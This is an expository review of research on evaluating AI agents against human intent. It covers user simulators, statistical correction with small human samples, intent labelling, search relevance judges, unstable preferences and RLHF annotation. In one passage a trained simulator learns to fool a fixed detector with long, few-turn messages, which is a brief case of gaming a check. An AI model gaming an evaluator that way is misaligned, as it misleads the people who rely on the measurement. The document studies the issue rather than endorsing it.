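A τ-bench instruction specifies the simulated user's goal, but Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested models on a decision that the prompt leaves open. In an earlier study, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The study reported 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty.

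Wang and Hu gave language models the same 90 questions. People relied on 90.1% of the confident answers about college mathematics, while Mistral Small, the most accurate simulator overall, relied on 43.2%. Across all 15 reliance rates, Mistral Small differed from people by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Accurate differences would help a researcher choose which subjects deserve a human study, even if the levels were wrong, but with errors this large the researcher would be better off without the simulator.

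Giving the models a range of personalities didn't solve the problem. For Phi 3.5 mini, a small model, it cut the error in the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences from 10.3 to 17.2. Stronger models might do better. The largest that Wang and Hu tested had 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model. They compared the models with only one small human study, whose published data didn't include individual answers.

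### Training simulators on real conversations

Chatbots playing customers are polite, thorough and cooperative, probably because developers train them to be that way. Several groups have instead trained models specifically to play the user.

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 model-written replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 replies by people. Their measure of similarity to the target replies rose steadily for the synthetic data and barely changed for the real data. People mocked the poster or raised points that language models almost never raise. A researcher who had tested only on synthetic replies would have concluded that the training worked. Similarly, a recovery test can succeed because the same kind of model produces and interprets the data.

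In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They first trained it to imitate the users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying everything in a given intent, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector, a second model trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones. They kept retraining the detector because a simulator trained against a fixed one soon learned to fool it with long messages in very few turns.

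They call a simulated conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of the intent, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying the instruction, and gets past at least one of three detectors.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| Real users | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% |
| Best simulator released earlier | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to play a user | 6.7% |

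This is a big improvement, although the standard is lenient. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0 also did worse as the intents became more complicated. With seven separate requirements, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, though no earlier simulator reached 1%. The test involved only chat, so it doesn't show how well UserLM-2.0 would play an airline customer whose agent has to change a database.

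Unlike the scripts in τ-bench, these intents came from people who wanted something before any researcher was involved. But a language model wrote each intent down after reading the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks for a packing list, reads it, and then asks for a second list for her daughter. The extracted intent contains both requests from the start, so the simulator has to learn to hold back the second, which the real user may not have thought of when she made the first.

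The same problem affects one of the study's comparisons. Real users conveyed 56% of their intent in the first message, while two general-purpose models told to play users conveyed 70% to 77%. This shows that the models reveal too much too early, but not how much of the remaining 44% real users already had in mind.

In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the simulator which of six things to do in each message, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a detail it asked for. Their simulator followed these instructions 86.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier simulator trained for the purpose. One language model labelled the training data, determined which messages earned a reward and scored the results, so the simulator may partly have learned what that model labels a correction. A researcher who uses the method must also decide what the user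 does next, which in a real conversation depends on what the user wants.

Simulators are also flawed judges. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than participants did, on a question with only three possible answers. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes training the simulator to rate the assistant from 1 to 5 after every turn, aiming to match real users' ratings.

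### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Despite these findings, simulation can still be useful if researchers know how far off its results are. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to combine simulated and human data. The method gives valid confidence intervals however bad the model's predictions are, and the intervals get narrower as the predictions improve.

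For a success rate, the estimate is

simulated mean on all tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) on the shared tasks

A hypothetical airline tests its agent on 2,000 simulated tasks and finds a success rate of 78%. It then picks 150 of these tasks at random and has people play the customer. On these 150 tasks, the agent succeeds 64% of the time with people and 77% with the simulator. The simulated success rate is therefore 13 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 78 − 13 = 65%.

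The estimate's precision depends on how often people and the simulator disagree about individual tasks. Count the difference as −1 if only the simulator's run passes, +1 if only the person's does, and 0 if they agree. The standard error is then

√(variance of simulated results / 2,000 + variance of differences / 150)

If they disagree on 15% of tasks, the differences have a variance of 0.15 − 0.13² = 0.133. The simulated results have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. This gives a standard error of about 3.1 points.

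| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 78% | 0.9 |
| People only | 64% | 3.9 |
| Corrected, 15% disagreement | 65% | 3.1 |
| Corrected, 32% disagreement | 65% | 4.6 |

The uncorrected simulation looks the most precise, but its estimate is 13 points higher than the corrected one. With 15% disagreement, the correction makes 150 human runs as informative as about 237 human runs alone. With 32% disagreement, the airline would have got a more precise answer by ignoring the simulator. Using the simulator improves precision only when disagreement is below about 23%.

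The simulator is 13 points too optimistic in both cases, so its usefulness depends on whether it can predict which tasks people will fail, not on the size of its bias. A simulator with the right average could still be useless if it failed on different tasks than people do. Seshadri and colleagues found errors at different levels of difficulty, which suggests this can happen.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) removes most of the danger by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

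human mean + λ × (simulated mean on all tasks − simulated mean on the shared tasks)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and 64 + (78 − 77) is again 65%. With λ = 0, the simulator has no influence. The method chooses λ from the data. In the airline example, the best λ would be about 0.72 with 15% disagreement, giving a standard error of 3.0 points, and about 0.27 with 32% disagreement, giving 3.8 points. A poor simulator then does almost no harm to the estimate, though it adds almost nothing to the 150 human runs.

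Even a perfect simulator would produce different results from people on some tasks, because the agent itself is inconsistent. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. The airline could reduce this noise by running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the results.

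The correction also works only if the airline chooses the shared tasks at random, doesn't tune the simulator on the human runs used for the correction, and recruits participants who resemble its customers. If all the participants spoke Standard American English, the estimate could be far too high for customers who don't. The correction applies to only one version of the agent. An update may improve the agent's results with the simulator but not with people, so the airline can't assume that the gap will still be 13 points.

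### The goal after the correction

The goal is still scripted, so the 65% estimates how often the agent would produce the researchers' chosen database state if people played these customers. More human runs would make that estimate more precise, but the airline still would not know how often the agent gives customers what they want. If people booking their own trips got what they wanted only half the time, the 150 differences could not reveal it, because each one compares a person and a simulator working from the same script.

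The airline could replace the database check with the participants' own ratings, since the correction works for ratings as well as for passes and failures. That would remove the mismatch Zhou and colleagues found between the check and the participants' ratings. But the participants would still be rating how well the agent served a character.

To correct for the goal as well, the airline would need customers planning their own trips. To play such a customer, the simulator would need a written description of what she wanted, including details she may have decided on only during the conversation. An annotator or a model could write this description afterwards from the transcript, as a model did for the WildChat conversations. The correction would then depend on whether the description was right.

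## Intent labels written by researchers and annotators

Researchers get written labels for intent in two ways. They can write a task, record someone carrying it out and use the task text as the label, or they can start with recorded behaviour and ask an annotator what it was for. The recording may not show what the person was told to do, even though the task text states it correctly. Annotators write labels that fit the recording, but the person may have wanted something else.

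### Guessing the task from the recording

Developers of automated agents have collected thousands of recordings of people carrying out written tasks on websites and phones. The agent is given the task and has to produce the clicks. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) reverses this by giving a model the screenshots and clicks and having it write the task. The paper uses Mind2Web for websites and a filtered collection called Android in the Zoo for phones.

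Under the researchers' rule, two descriptions of an intent match fully if each satisfies the other. One description satisfies another if every reasonable way of carrying out the first also carries out the second. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the reverse isn't true, so these two match only partially.

To see how well people do, Berkovitch and colleagues had two language-processing specialists who were new to the data each describe 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings.

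| Descriptions compared | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: writer and task text | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web: the two writers | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Android: writer and task text | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android: the two writers | 94% | 4% | 2% |

About a quarter of the Android descriptions didn't fully match the task, though they look nearly perfect in the last row. Two descriptions that both match the task must also match each other, so the figures imply that the writers agreed with each other but not with the task on about a fifth of the Android recordings. On the web, this happened about 8% of the time.

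On Android, the shared description was usually too general. One task was "Turn WiFi on", but the WiFi was already on. The recording shows someone opening the settings and changing nothing, so a writer would reasonably describe it as "Show WiFi settings".

In a worse example, from the web, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the only such truck was also the cheapest on the list. Both writers thought the person wanted the cheapest truck. A helper that learned this would book the wrong truck if another one became cheaper.

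The instructions asked writers for the most likely goal, and Berkovitch and colleagues found that writers chose the most natural explanation when no action pointed to a less likely one. Two writers with similar ideas about why people rent trucks will then make the same guess, so their agreement partly measures those shared ideas. The guess is most likely to be wrong when the user wants something unusual.

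Cohen and colleagues base their suggested practical upper bound on figures of 80% and 76%, which they cite as the rates at which people's descriptions matched each other. Both figures actually come from comparing people's descriptions with the task text. The difference matters on Android, where people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time. A model has little chance of reaching 94% against the task texts, because the recordings often don't reveal what those texts say.

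Real recordings would probably be even harder. Berkovitch and colleagues rejected about 5% of the web examples and 17% of the Android ones, mostly because the recorded actions didn't complete the task or the screenshots were unusable. They also point out that real users switch between tasks and change their goals. A traveller who compares flights and then gives up still had an intent, even though she didn't complete a task.

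### Deleting what the recording doesn't show

A model can also learn to invent details when its training labels contain information that the recording doesn't. Cohen and colleagues split intent inference between two models. The first summarises each screen and action, and the second turns the summaries into a sentence about the user's intent. The full task texts included details that the summaries left out, so when the second model was trained on those texts, it learned to fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

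Cohen and colleagues had a language model delete from each training label everything that the summaries didn't contain. On Mind2Web, the share of the trained model's stated facts that were in the true label rose from 75.6% to 81.4%, while the share of the label's facts that the model found fell from 77.3% to 74.6%. The gain is worth the loss for a helper that acts on what it infers, since an invented date could lead to a wrong booking. The test labels still contained the kinds of detail deleted from the training labels, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test.

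Cohen and colleagues also changed the scoring labels for a second phone dataset, AndroidControl. They had experts write new descriptions of 100 recordings, using Berkovitch and colleagues' procedure. The score here is F1, which combines the two shares above and runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Scored against dataset labels | Scored against experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, two stages | 0.596 | 0.701 |
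| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model | 0.635 | 0.724 |

Both models gained about 0.1 without any change to their answers. Some of this gain is justified, since the dataset labels include tasks like deleting emails that didn't exist. But the reference intent also changed from the task the participant was given to what an expert thinks she was doing. If an expert and a model both guess that a participant wanted the cheapest truck, the model gets full marks even if she was given a different task.

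The deletions can also remove the user's reasons for a request. Cohen and colleagues cleaned the AndroidControl labels with a prompt that removes text irrelevant to the user's objective. In one of its examples, a user is tired of the bustle of the world, wants a peaceful mind and asks for a recording of "Casta diva". The cleaned label keeps only the song. That is enough to test whether a model can identify which song someone played. But if the app didn't have the song, the deleted sentence would be the best guide to a replacement.

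The first model records its guesses about the user's underlying intent in a separate field, which the system discards because such guesses made the final sentence worse. This makes sense if the aim is to describe visible behaviour accurately. The results then show how well the system identifies what a viewer could confirm, which is a narrower question than whether it identifies what the user wanted. A test could cover more of the original question by keeping the deleted details and rewarding a model for recognising that it can't tell.

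### When there was no task text

Recordings of people pursuing their own goals come without a task text, so someone has to label the intent afterwards. *SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,905 Amazon shopping sessions. After each product in a session, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated a guess at what the shopper might want. For example, a shopper who moved from flashy red shoes to plain white ones and then to much cheaper ones might want something simple and cheap.

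Paid workers then rated a sample of these proposals on a four-point scale. They judged whether an intention fitted the next product, whether a feature such as colour explained the shopper's interest in it, and whether a stated reason for switching products was plausible. They also chose whether the site should next show similar products or different ones. Yang and colleagues call the question about features the most subjective. The study had only records of what the shoppers had viewed. If a shopper was looking for a present for her brother and the model never proposed that, the workers couldn't confirm it.

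On three of the four questions, no model that Yang and colleagues tested was more accurate than a program that always gave the most common answer. The models may have been bad at interpreting shopping sessions, or the workers' answers may have depended on personal guesses that no model could predict. Three researchers examined 200 of GPT-4o's errors and attributed 47.5% to the model's poor use of the information it had and 24% to mismatches between the annotation and the task. Newer models may do better, but a higher score would mean only that they agree with the workers more often.

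In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) used video from cameras that people wore while cooking, repairing things or gardening. Annotators divided 32 videos into 3,014 short steps. For each step, they wrote what the person was trying to do, why it mattered for the larger activity, and what the person did next. A model sees the video only until just before the step's outcome becomes visible.

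Auditors reviewed 756 steps and found that 95.8% met all their criteria, including that the video supported the stated intent. When three new people tried to infer the labels for 320 steps, they scored 70.7 out of 100 on average, about 17 points above the best model on the same steps. Some of the shortfall comes from real uncertainty about the future, because people saw several reasonable next actions for about a third of the steps.

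The label for the next action is easier to trust than the other two, because the annotators could watch the rest of the video and write down what happened. They couldn't check the purpose label this way, because they had no account from the person wearing the camera. They also knew how each step ended, which helps. When Pan and colleagues showed four models the outcome, the models' average score for the immediate goal rose by 7.8 points. But hindsight may mislead an annotator when a step goes wrong. If a cook means to fold an omelette, tears it and decides to scramble the eggs, a viewer could easily conclude that she wanted scrambled eggs all along.

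### Searchers judging their own searches

Neither benchmark measures how much the labels would change if the people whose intent they describe had written them. Research on web search comes closer to measuring this. Search companies usually take a query from their logs and ask a paid judge which results are better. The judge didn't issue the query, so she first has to guess what the searcher wanted.

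In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) instead asked paid judges to submit queries from their Google history that they had issued for personal reasons. The researchers collected 23,530 queries and used between 4,420 and 5,000 of them in each of six experiments. For each query, its owner and five other judges, chosen at random, were to compare two lists of ten results and pick the one they would prefer if they had issued the query. The software didn't show judges which queries were their own.

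In five experiments, Chouldechova and Mease made one list worse on purpose, on the principle that changing Google's order makes the results worse on average. This gave them a standard that came from neither the owners nor the others. A judge scored 1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one. The number of judgments needed to show that one list is better is roughly

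(1.96 × standard deviation of the scores / average score)²

For a given spread, the number of judgments needed falls with the square of the average, so a small difference between judges can matter a lot. If owners average 0.14 and the others average 0.10, with the same spread, owners need only about half as many judgments.

| How the worse list differed | Owners' judgments needed | Others' judgments needed | Saving |
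|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 below the same top result | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Result 21 inserted in fifth place in a list of result 1 and results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

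Owners' and others' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount in the first, second and fifth experiments. In the fifth, which used queries of five words or more, owners chose the worse list less often. This makes sense, because someone who typed "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" knows whether "Mastercard" matters.

Owners might also have recognised results they had seen before, because the better list in the experiments with the two largest savings was Google's own top ten. But Google's top ten was also the better list in the third experiment, where owners had no advantage, so memory probably doesn't explain everything. Chouldechova and Mease designed the first experiment to rule out memory by making both lists differ from Google's in every place except the top one. Its 21% saving is therefore less likely to be due to memory than the 44% saving.

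The sample wasn't typical of all searches. People chose which query to submit, were told to leave out anything very personal, and submitted only about half as many misspelled queries as a random sample from Google's logs contained. Other features of the design may understate the owners' advantage. Some owners judged a query months after submitting it and may have forgotten part of what they wanted. The standard also counts the list that is better on average as the right answer, so an owner who preferred the other list lost a point for saying so.

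The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Earlier judges had rated it fairly negatively, but live traffic data were much closer to neutral. In the new experiment, non-owners again disliked the change and owners were about neutral. Relying on non-owners' ratings could therefore have led Google to reject a change that did real users little harm. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't publish details of the change or the traffic data, and admit that this makes the case unconvincing to readers. It is the only one of the six experiments in which the choice of judges might have changed a real decision.

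### When another judge will do

Older research suggests that the choice of judge hardly matters. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, provides test collections with topics, documents and judgments of which documents are relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) checked whether the ranking of search systems depends on who makes those judgments. In one part of the study, NIST had three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics and ranked the systems using different combinations of them.

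The judges disagreed substantially, but the rankings of systems barely changed. NIST reported an average Kendall's τ of 0.938. This statistic measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Changing the judges therefore reversed the order of only about 3% of the pairs of systems.

Rankings can be this stable because many disagreements affect all systems alike. A strict judge lowers every system's score, and random differences average out over many topics. But the order can change if the judges' errors favour one system. Suppose one booking helper always infers that travellers want the lowest fare, and another detects when they want to sleep late. If annotators label every cheap booking "wanted the cheapest flight", the first helper will score higher, however many annotators there are.

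Voorhees's result doesn't rule this out for people's own goals. The original judges had written the topics, but Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* that such topics need not come from anyone's real needs. The comparison is partly between different people's interpretations of an invented need, including those of the person who invented it.

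The labels in a newer collection, from TREC 2019, are further removed from the searcher, because its queries came from the logs of the search engine Bing without any description of what the searcher wanted. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) re-judged 43 of these queries in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight researchers shared the work, with two assigned to each query. The original judge and the two new ones all gave a document the same grade on a four-grade scale only 11% to 19% of the time, depending on the group. With just two grades, relevant or not, all three still agreed less than 50% of the time. Agreement on the whole collection may be higher, because the sample contained relatively few irrelevant documents, on which people probably agree more easily.

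Parry and colleagues also asked the new judges to describe the need they imagined behind each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one judge imagined a person worried about a sibling's future, while the other imagined a medical reader who knew the definitions and only wanted to know how the two conditions were connected. Both interpretations are reasonable, and nobody knows whether either resembles the person who typed the query.

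The system rankings nevertheless stayed similar when Parry and colleagues used only new judgments, with an average τ of 0.88. This confirms Voorhees's result for short queries and modern systems, but it shows only that one group of outside judges can replace another. Judgments from the searchers themselves might have produced a different ranking, but they aren't available.

Systems that used large language models or had learned from their output changed position the most. Some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly in the rankings. Parry and colleagues also treated the new judges' grades as if a search system had produced them and scored them against the original judgments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best combination of human grades scored 0.81, while the best existing systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a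 system scoring above 0.81 may have learned the original judges' opinions instead of getting better at search. Similarly, an intent model that matches its annotators more closely than other people do may have learned those annotators' opinions instead of getting better at inferring intent.

*Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) compared relevance judgments by people who had created a topic, experts who hadn't, and people who were neither. The three groups agreed little, and the choice of group made small but consistent differences to systems' scores and rankings. Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues conclude that topic creators are preferable, but that non-experts may be able to stand in for the other two groups if researchers interpret differences between systems cautiously. A consistent difference is more worrying than a random one of the same size, because collecting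 more judgments won't remove it.

These results are compatible with those of Chouldechova and Mease. Outsiders' labels are usually good enough to rank a much stronger system above a weak one, even if many individual labels are wrong. They are riskier to use for evaluating a small change, as in Google's sixth experiment, or for supporting an absolute claim such as "the model understands 80% of users' goals".

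### Writing the need down

Outsiders may do better if the person explains what she wants. Wakeling and colleagues had 20 people, mostly staff and students at a university, describe search tasks they had recently done or were about to do. The researchers asked them for the purpose of the search, what would count as relevant and what someone else would need to know to do the search for them. The descriptions averaged 86 words. For each of 16 tasks, the person who had described it and five other people then judged the same 15 documents.

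The others agreed with the owner on 79% of the judgments. Agreement was 84% on tasks with a single clear answer, such as the year a building was completed, and 75% on open ones, such as the causes of the 2008 recession. These results suggest that much of the disagreement in other studies comes from missing information about the need. But the owners didn't judge a second time, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 21% was misunderstanding and how much was ordinary inconsistency.

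The written description also changed what some owners thought they were judging. One wondered whether to approach the task "from being me" or as a participant following the description. If owners follow the description, they will agree more with outsiders, even when it leaves out something the owners want. Owners also considered whether a document told them anything new, which outsiders could not know.

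Most users won't write 86 words before searching or booking a flight. Inferring intent is useful mainly because it saves them from writing full descriptions, so a test that relies on such descriptions leaves out much of the problem. Recruiting owners is also difficult. Chouldechova and Mease note that researchers can't trace the people behind logged queries and that volunteers drop out of long studies. They still expected owners to become necessary as search engines began to tailor results to a person's location, history and friends, because an outsider would have little basis for judging whether the results suited that person.

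## Evidence on whether people hold a stable intent

Search researchers treat the person who typed a query as the best authority on what she wanted, which works only if she wanted something definite. Psychologists and political scientists have found that people often answer questions about their preferences without having settled ones, and that their answers can depend on how someone asks. If a traveller works out how much an early start bothers her only when a booking site asks, the site had no fixed preference to infer beforehand.

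### Asking for one preference in two ways

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

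In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The students had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. The average price for a long shot was $3.56 above its average result, while safe bets sold for 7 cents below theirs.

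Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite only 3.1% of the time. Random slips can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that a share p of the students' true preferences were for the safe bet, and that students slipped at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. When they solved for p, they found that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

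People still reversed their preferences when they played for real money and received careful instructions. Of 14 people who played for cash, 11 reversed at least once. When the experimenter urged them to resolve the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning how someone could exploit them. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed their true feelings. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one man had chosen the safer bet three times, yet his last prices were 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one that he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

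Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that someone forms while answering a question. Such preferences are a problem for a reference intent, because a helper that recommended the safe bet would often be right if a study took these students' choices as the truth, but often wrong if it took their prices.

The two bets in each pair had almost the same average result, so neither answer was a costly mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that people would reverse between options that differ more in value. The students still reported clear preferences. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high for choices they later reversed.

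### Answers without opinions

People can also answer questions they have no opinion about. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

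A simple mixture of people could produce that figure. If six of the 20 have firm opinions and the other 14 flip a coin each time, about seven of the 14 will match their earlier answer by luck, for a total of 13 matches. Converse calls this the "black and white" model. He tested it by comparing answers from three rounds of interviews. People's first and second answers predicted their third about equally well, whereas if opinions had drifted gradually, the second answers should have been better predictors. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse thinks that a small third group had really changed their minds about those.

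A badly written question could also produce unstable answers. Converse therefore looked at people who had brought up a subject on their own elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question about it were much more stable, so the question worked for people who cared about the subject.

This result also limits how far the finding applies to intent inference. A traveller booking her own flight resembles the people who cared, but a paid worker comparing two chatbot answers to a stranger's question may not.

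### What a missed swap proves

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with what she rejected and see whether she notices. In a well-known study of choices between faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the same test with the kind of comparison developers use to train chatbots.

Fifty paid annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the annotator the answer they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, the software showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The annotators did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

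| What the annotator wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| This is not the answer I chose | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer she had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer she had rejected | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to trace to either | 35.5% |

A missed swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. The page showed one text, with no label and nothing to compare it with, so an annotator could miss the swap by forgetting which of two unfamiliar paragraphs she had picked. She might still pick the same one if she saw both again. About a third of the explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that these annotators remembered their reasons and overlooked the text in front of them. Nine annotators noticed the swaps but objected to none of them, and described them only in a questionnaire afterwards. To find out whether the choices were stable, a researcher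 would have to show people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

The misses do show that a person's acceptance of a recorded choice is weak evidence that the record is right, even when they give a detailed reason. One annotator chose an answer that explained Lucifer's link with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The same problem could affect studies that ask users to confirm what a system inferred about them.

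The annotators also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs were probably close or confusing. But two people can disagree while each holds a stable view, so this figure doesn't show whether people's intents are stable either.

### How wrong labels hide

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons before training reward models on it. The strength of a model's signal is its average margin, which is how much higher it scores the preferred answer than the other one. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

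The standard choice rule explains most of this gap. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which the rule reads as a difference of one point when b is 1. If a share e of the labels flips at random, the share for A becomes

0.73(1 − e) + 0.27e

When e is 23.5%, A's share is about 62%, which the rule converts to half a point. The margin has halved, but A still ranks first, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not see the problem.

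The flipped-label experiment shows how much harm wrong labels would do, but not how many there are. It doesn't measure the effect of choice blindness, because people in the annotation study made their real choices before the swap, so a missed swap didn't put a wrong label into any dataset.

Random flips may also be the wrong kind of error to test. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This may be a concern because people are probably most likely to construct their answers in close calls, although the test flipped every label in the group, and people who answered at random would still match about half of the original labels.

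### Four kinds of answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether those judgements are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response.

| Type | What is behind the answer | How to test for it |
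|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing; the person answers because someone asked | Repeat the same item later and look for large changes |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | Ask the same thing in different words |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task, or a habit such as favouring the first option | Change the order, and look for answers that make no sense |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly not fully settled | Check that answers hold over time and across wordings, fit related answers and predict behaviour |

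Consistency tests do not detect when annotators interpret the same term differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both may answer consistently. Researchers need interviews or comparisons between groups to discover such differences.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

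Those proportions describe only answers that had already changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were labeled non-attitudes.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

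Ghafouri and colleagues split raters at the median for consistency and repeatedly drew groups of five. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. They list 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Part of the effect may therefore come from changing the set of raters, regardless of their consistency.

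The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the verdict towards leniency. The scale could also explain the difference, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 is unlikely to give inconsistent ratings. If so, filtering for consistency might remove lenient raters along with careless ones. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to each rater were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which suggests that some of the differences between raters are real. All of its raters were in the United States. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting the data would produce a better reward model.

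### When the person changes

A preference can pass every consistency test and still change later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. They use the example to ask whether the assistant should follow her original request or the new one.

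They add a variable, θ, to the reward function. It stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change the world and also change θ. The value of a course of action is the sum over all steps of

R_θ(state, action, next state)

If θ never changes, this is the ordinary total reward. If θ changes, a researcher has to decide whether to score each step by the person's initial θ, her θ at that moment or her final θ. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" when no single course of action is best for every θ she might come to have.

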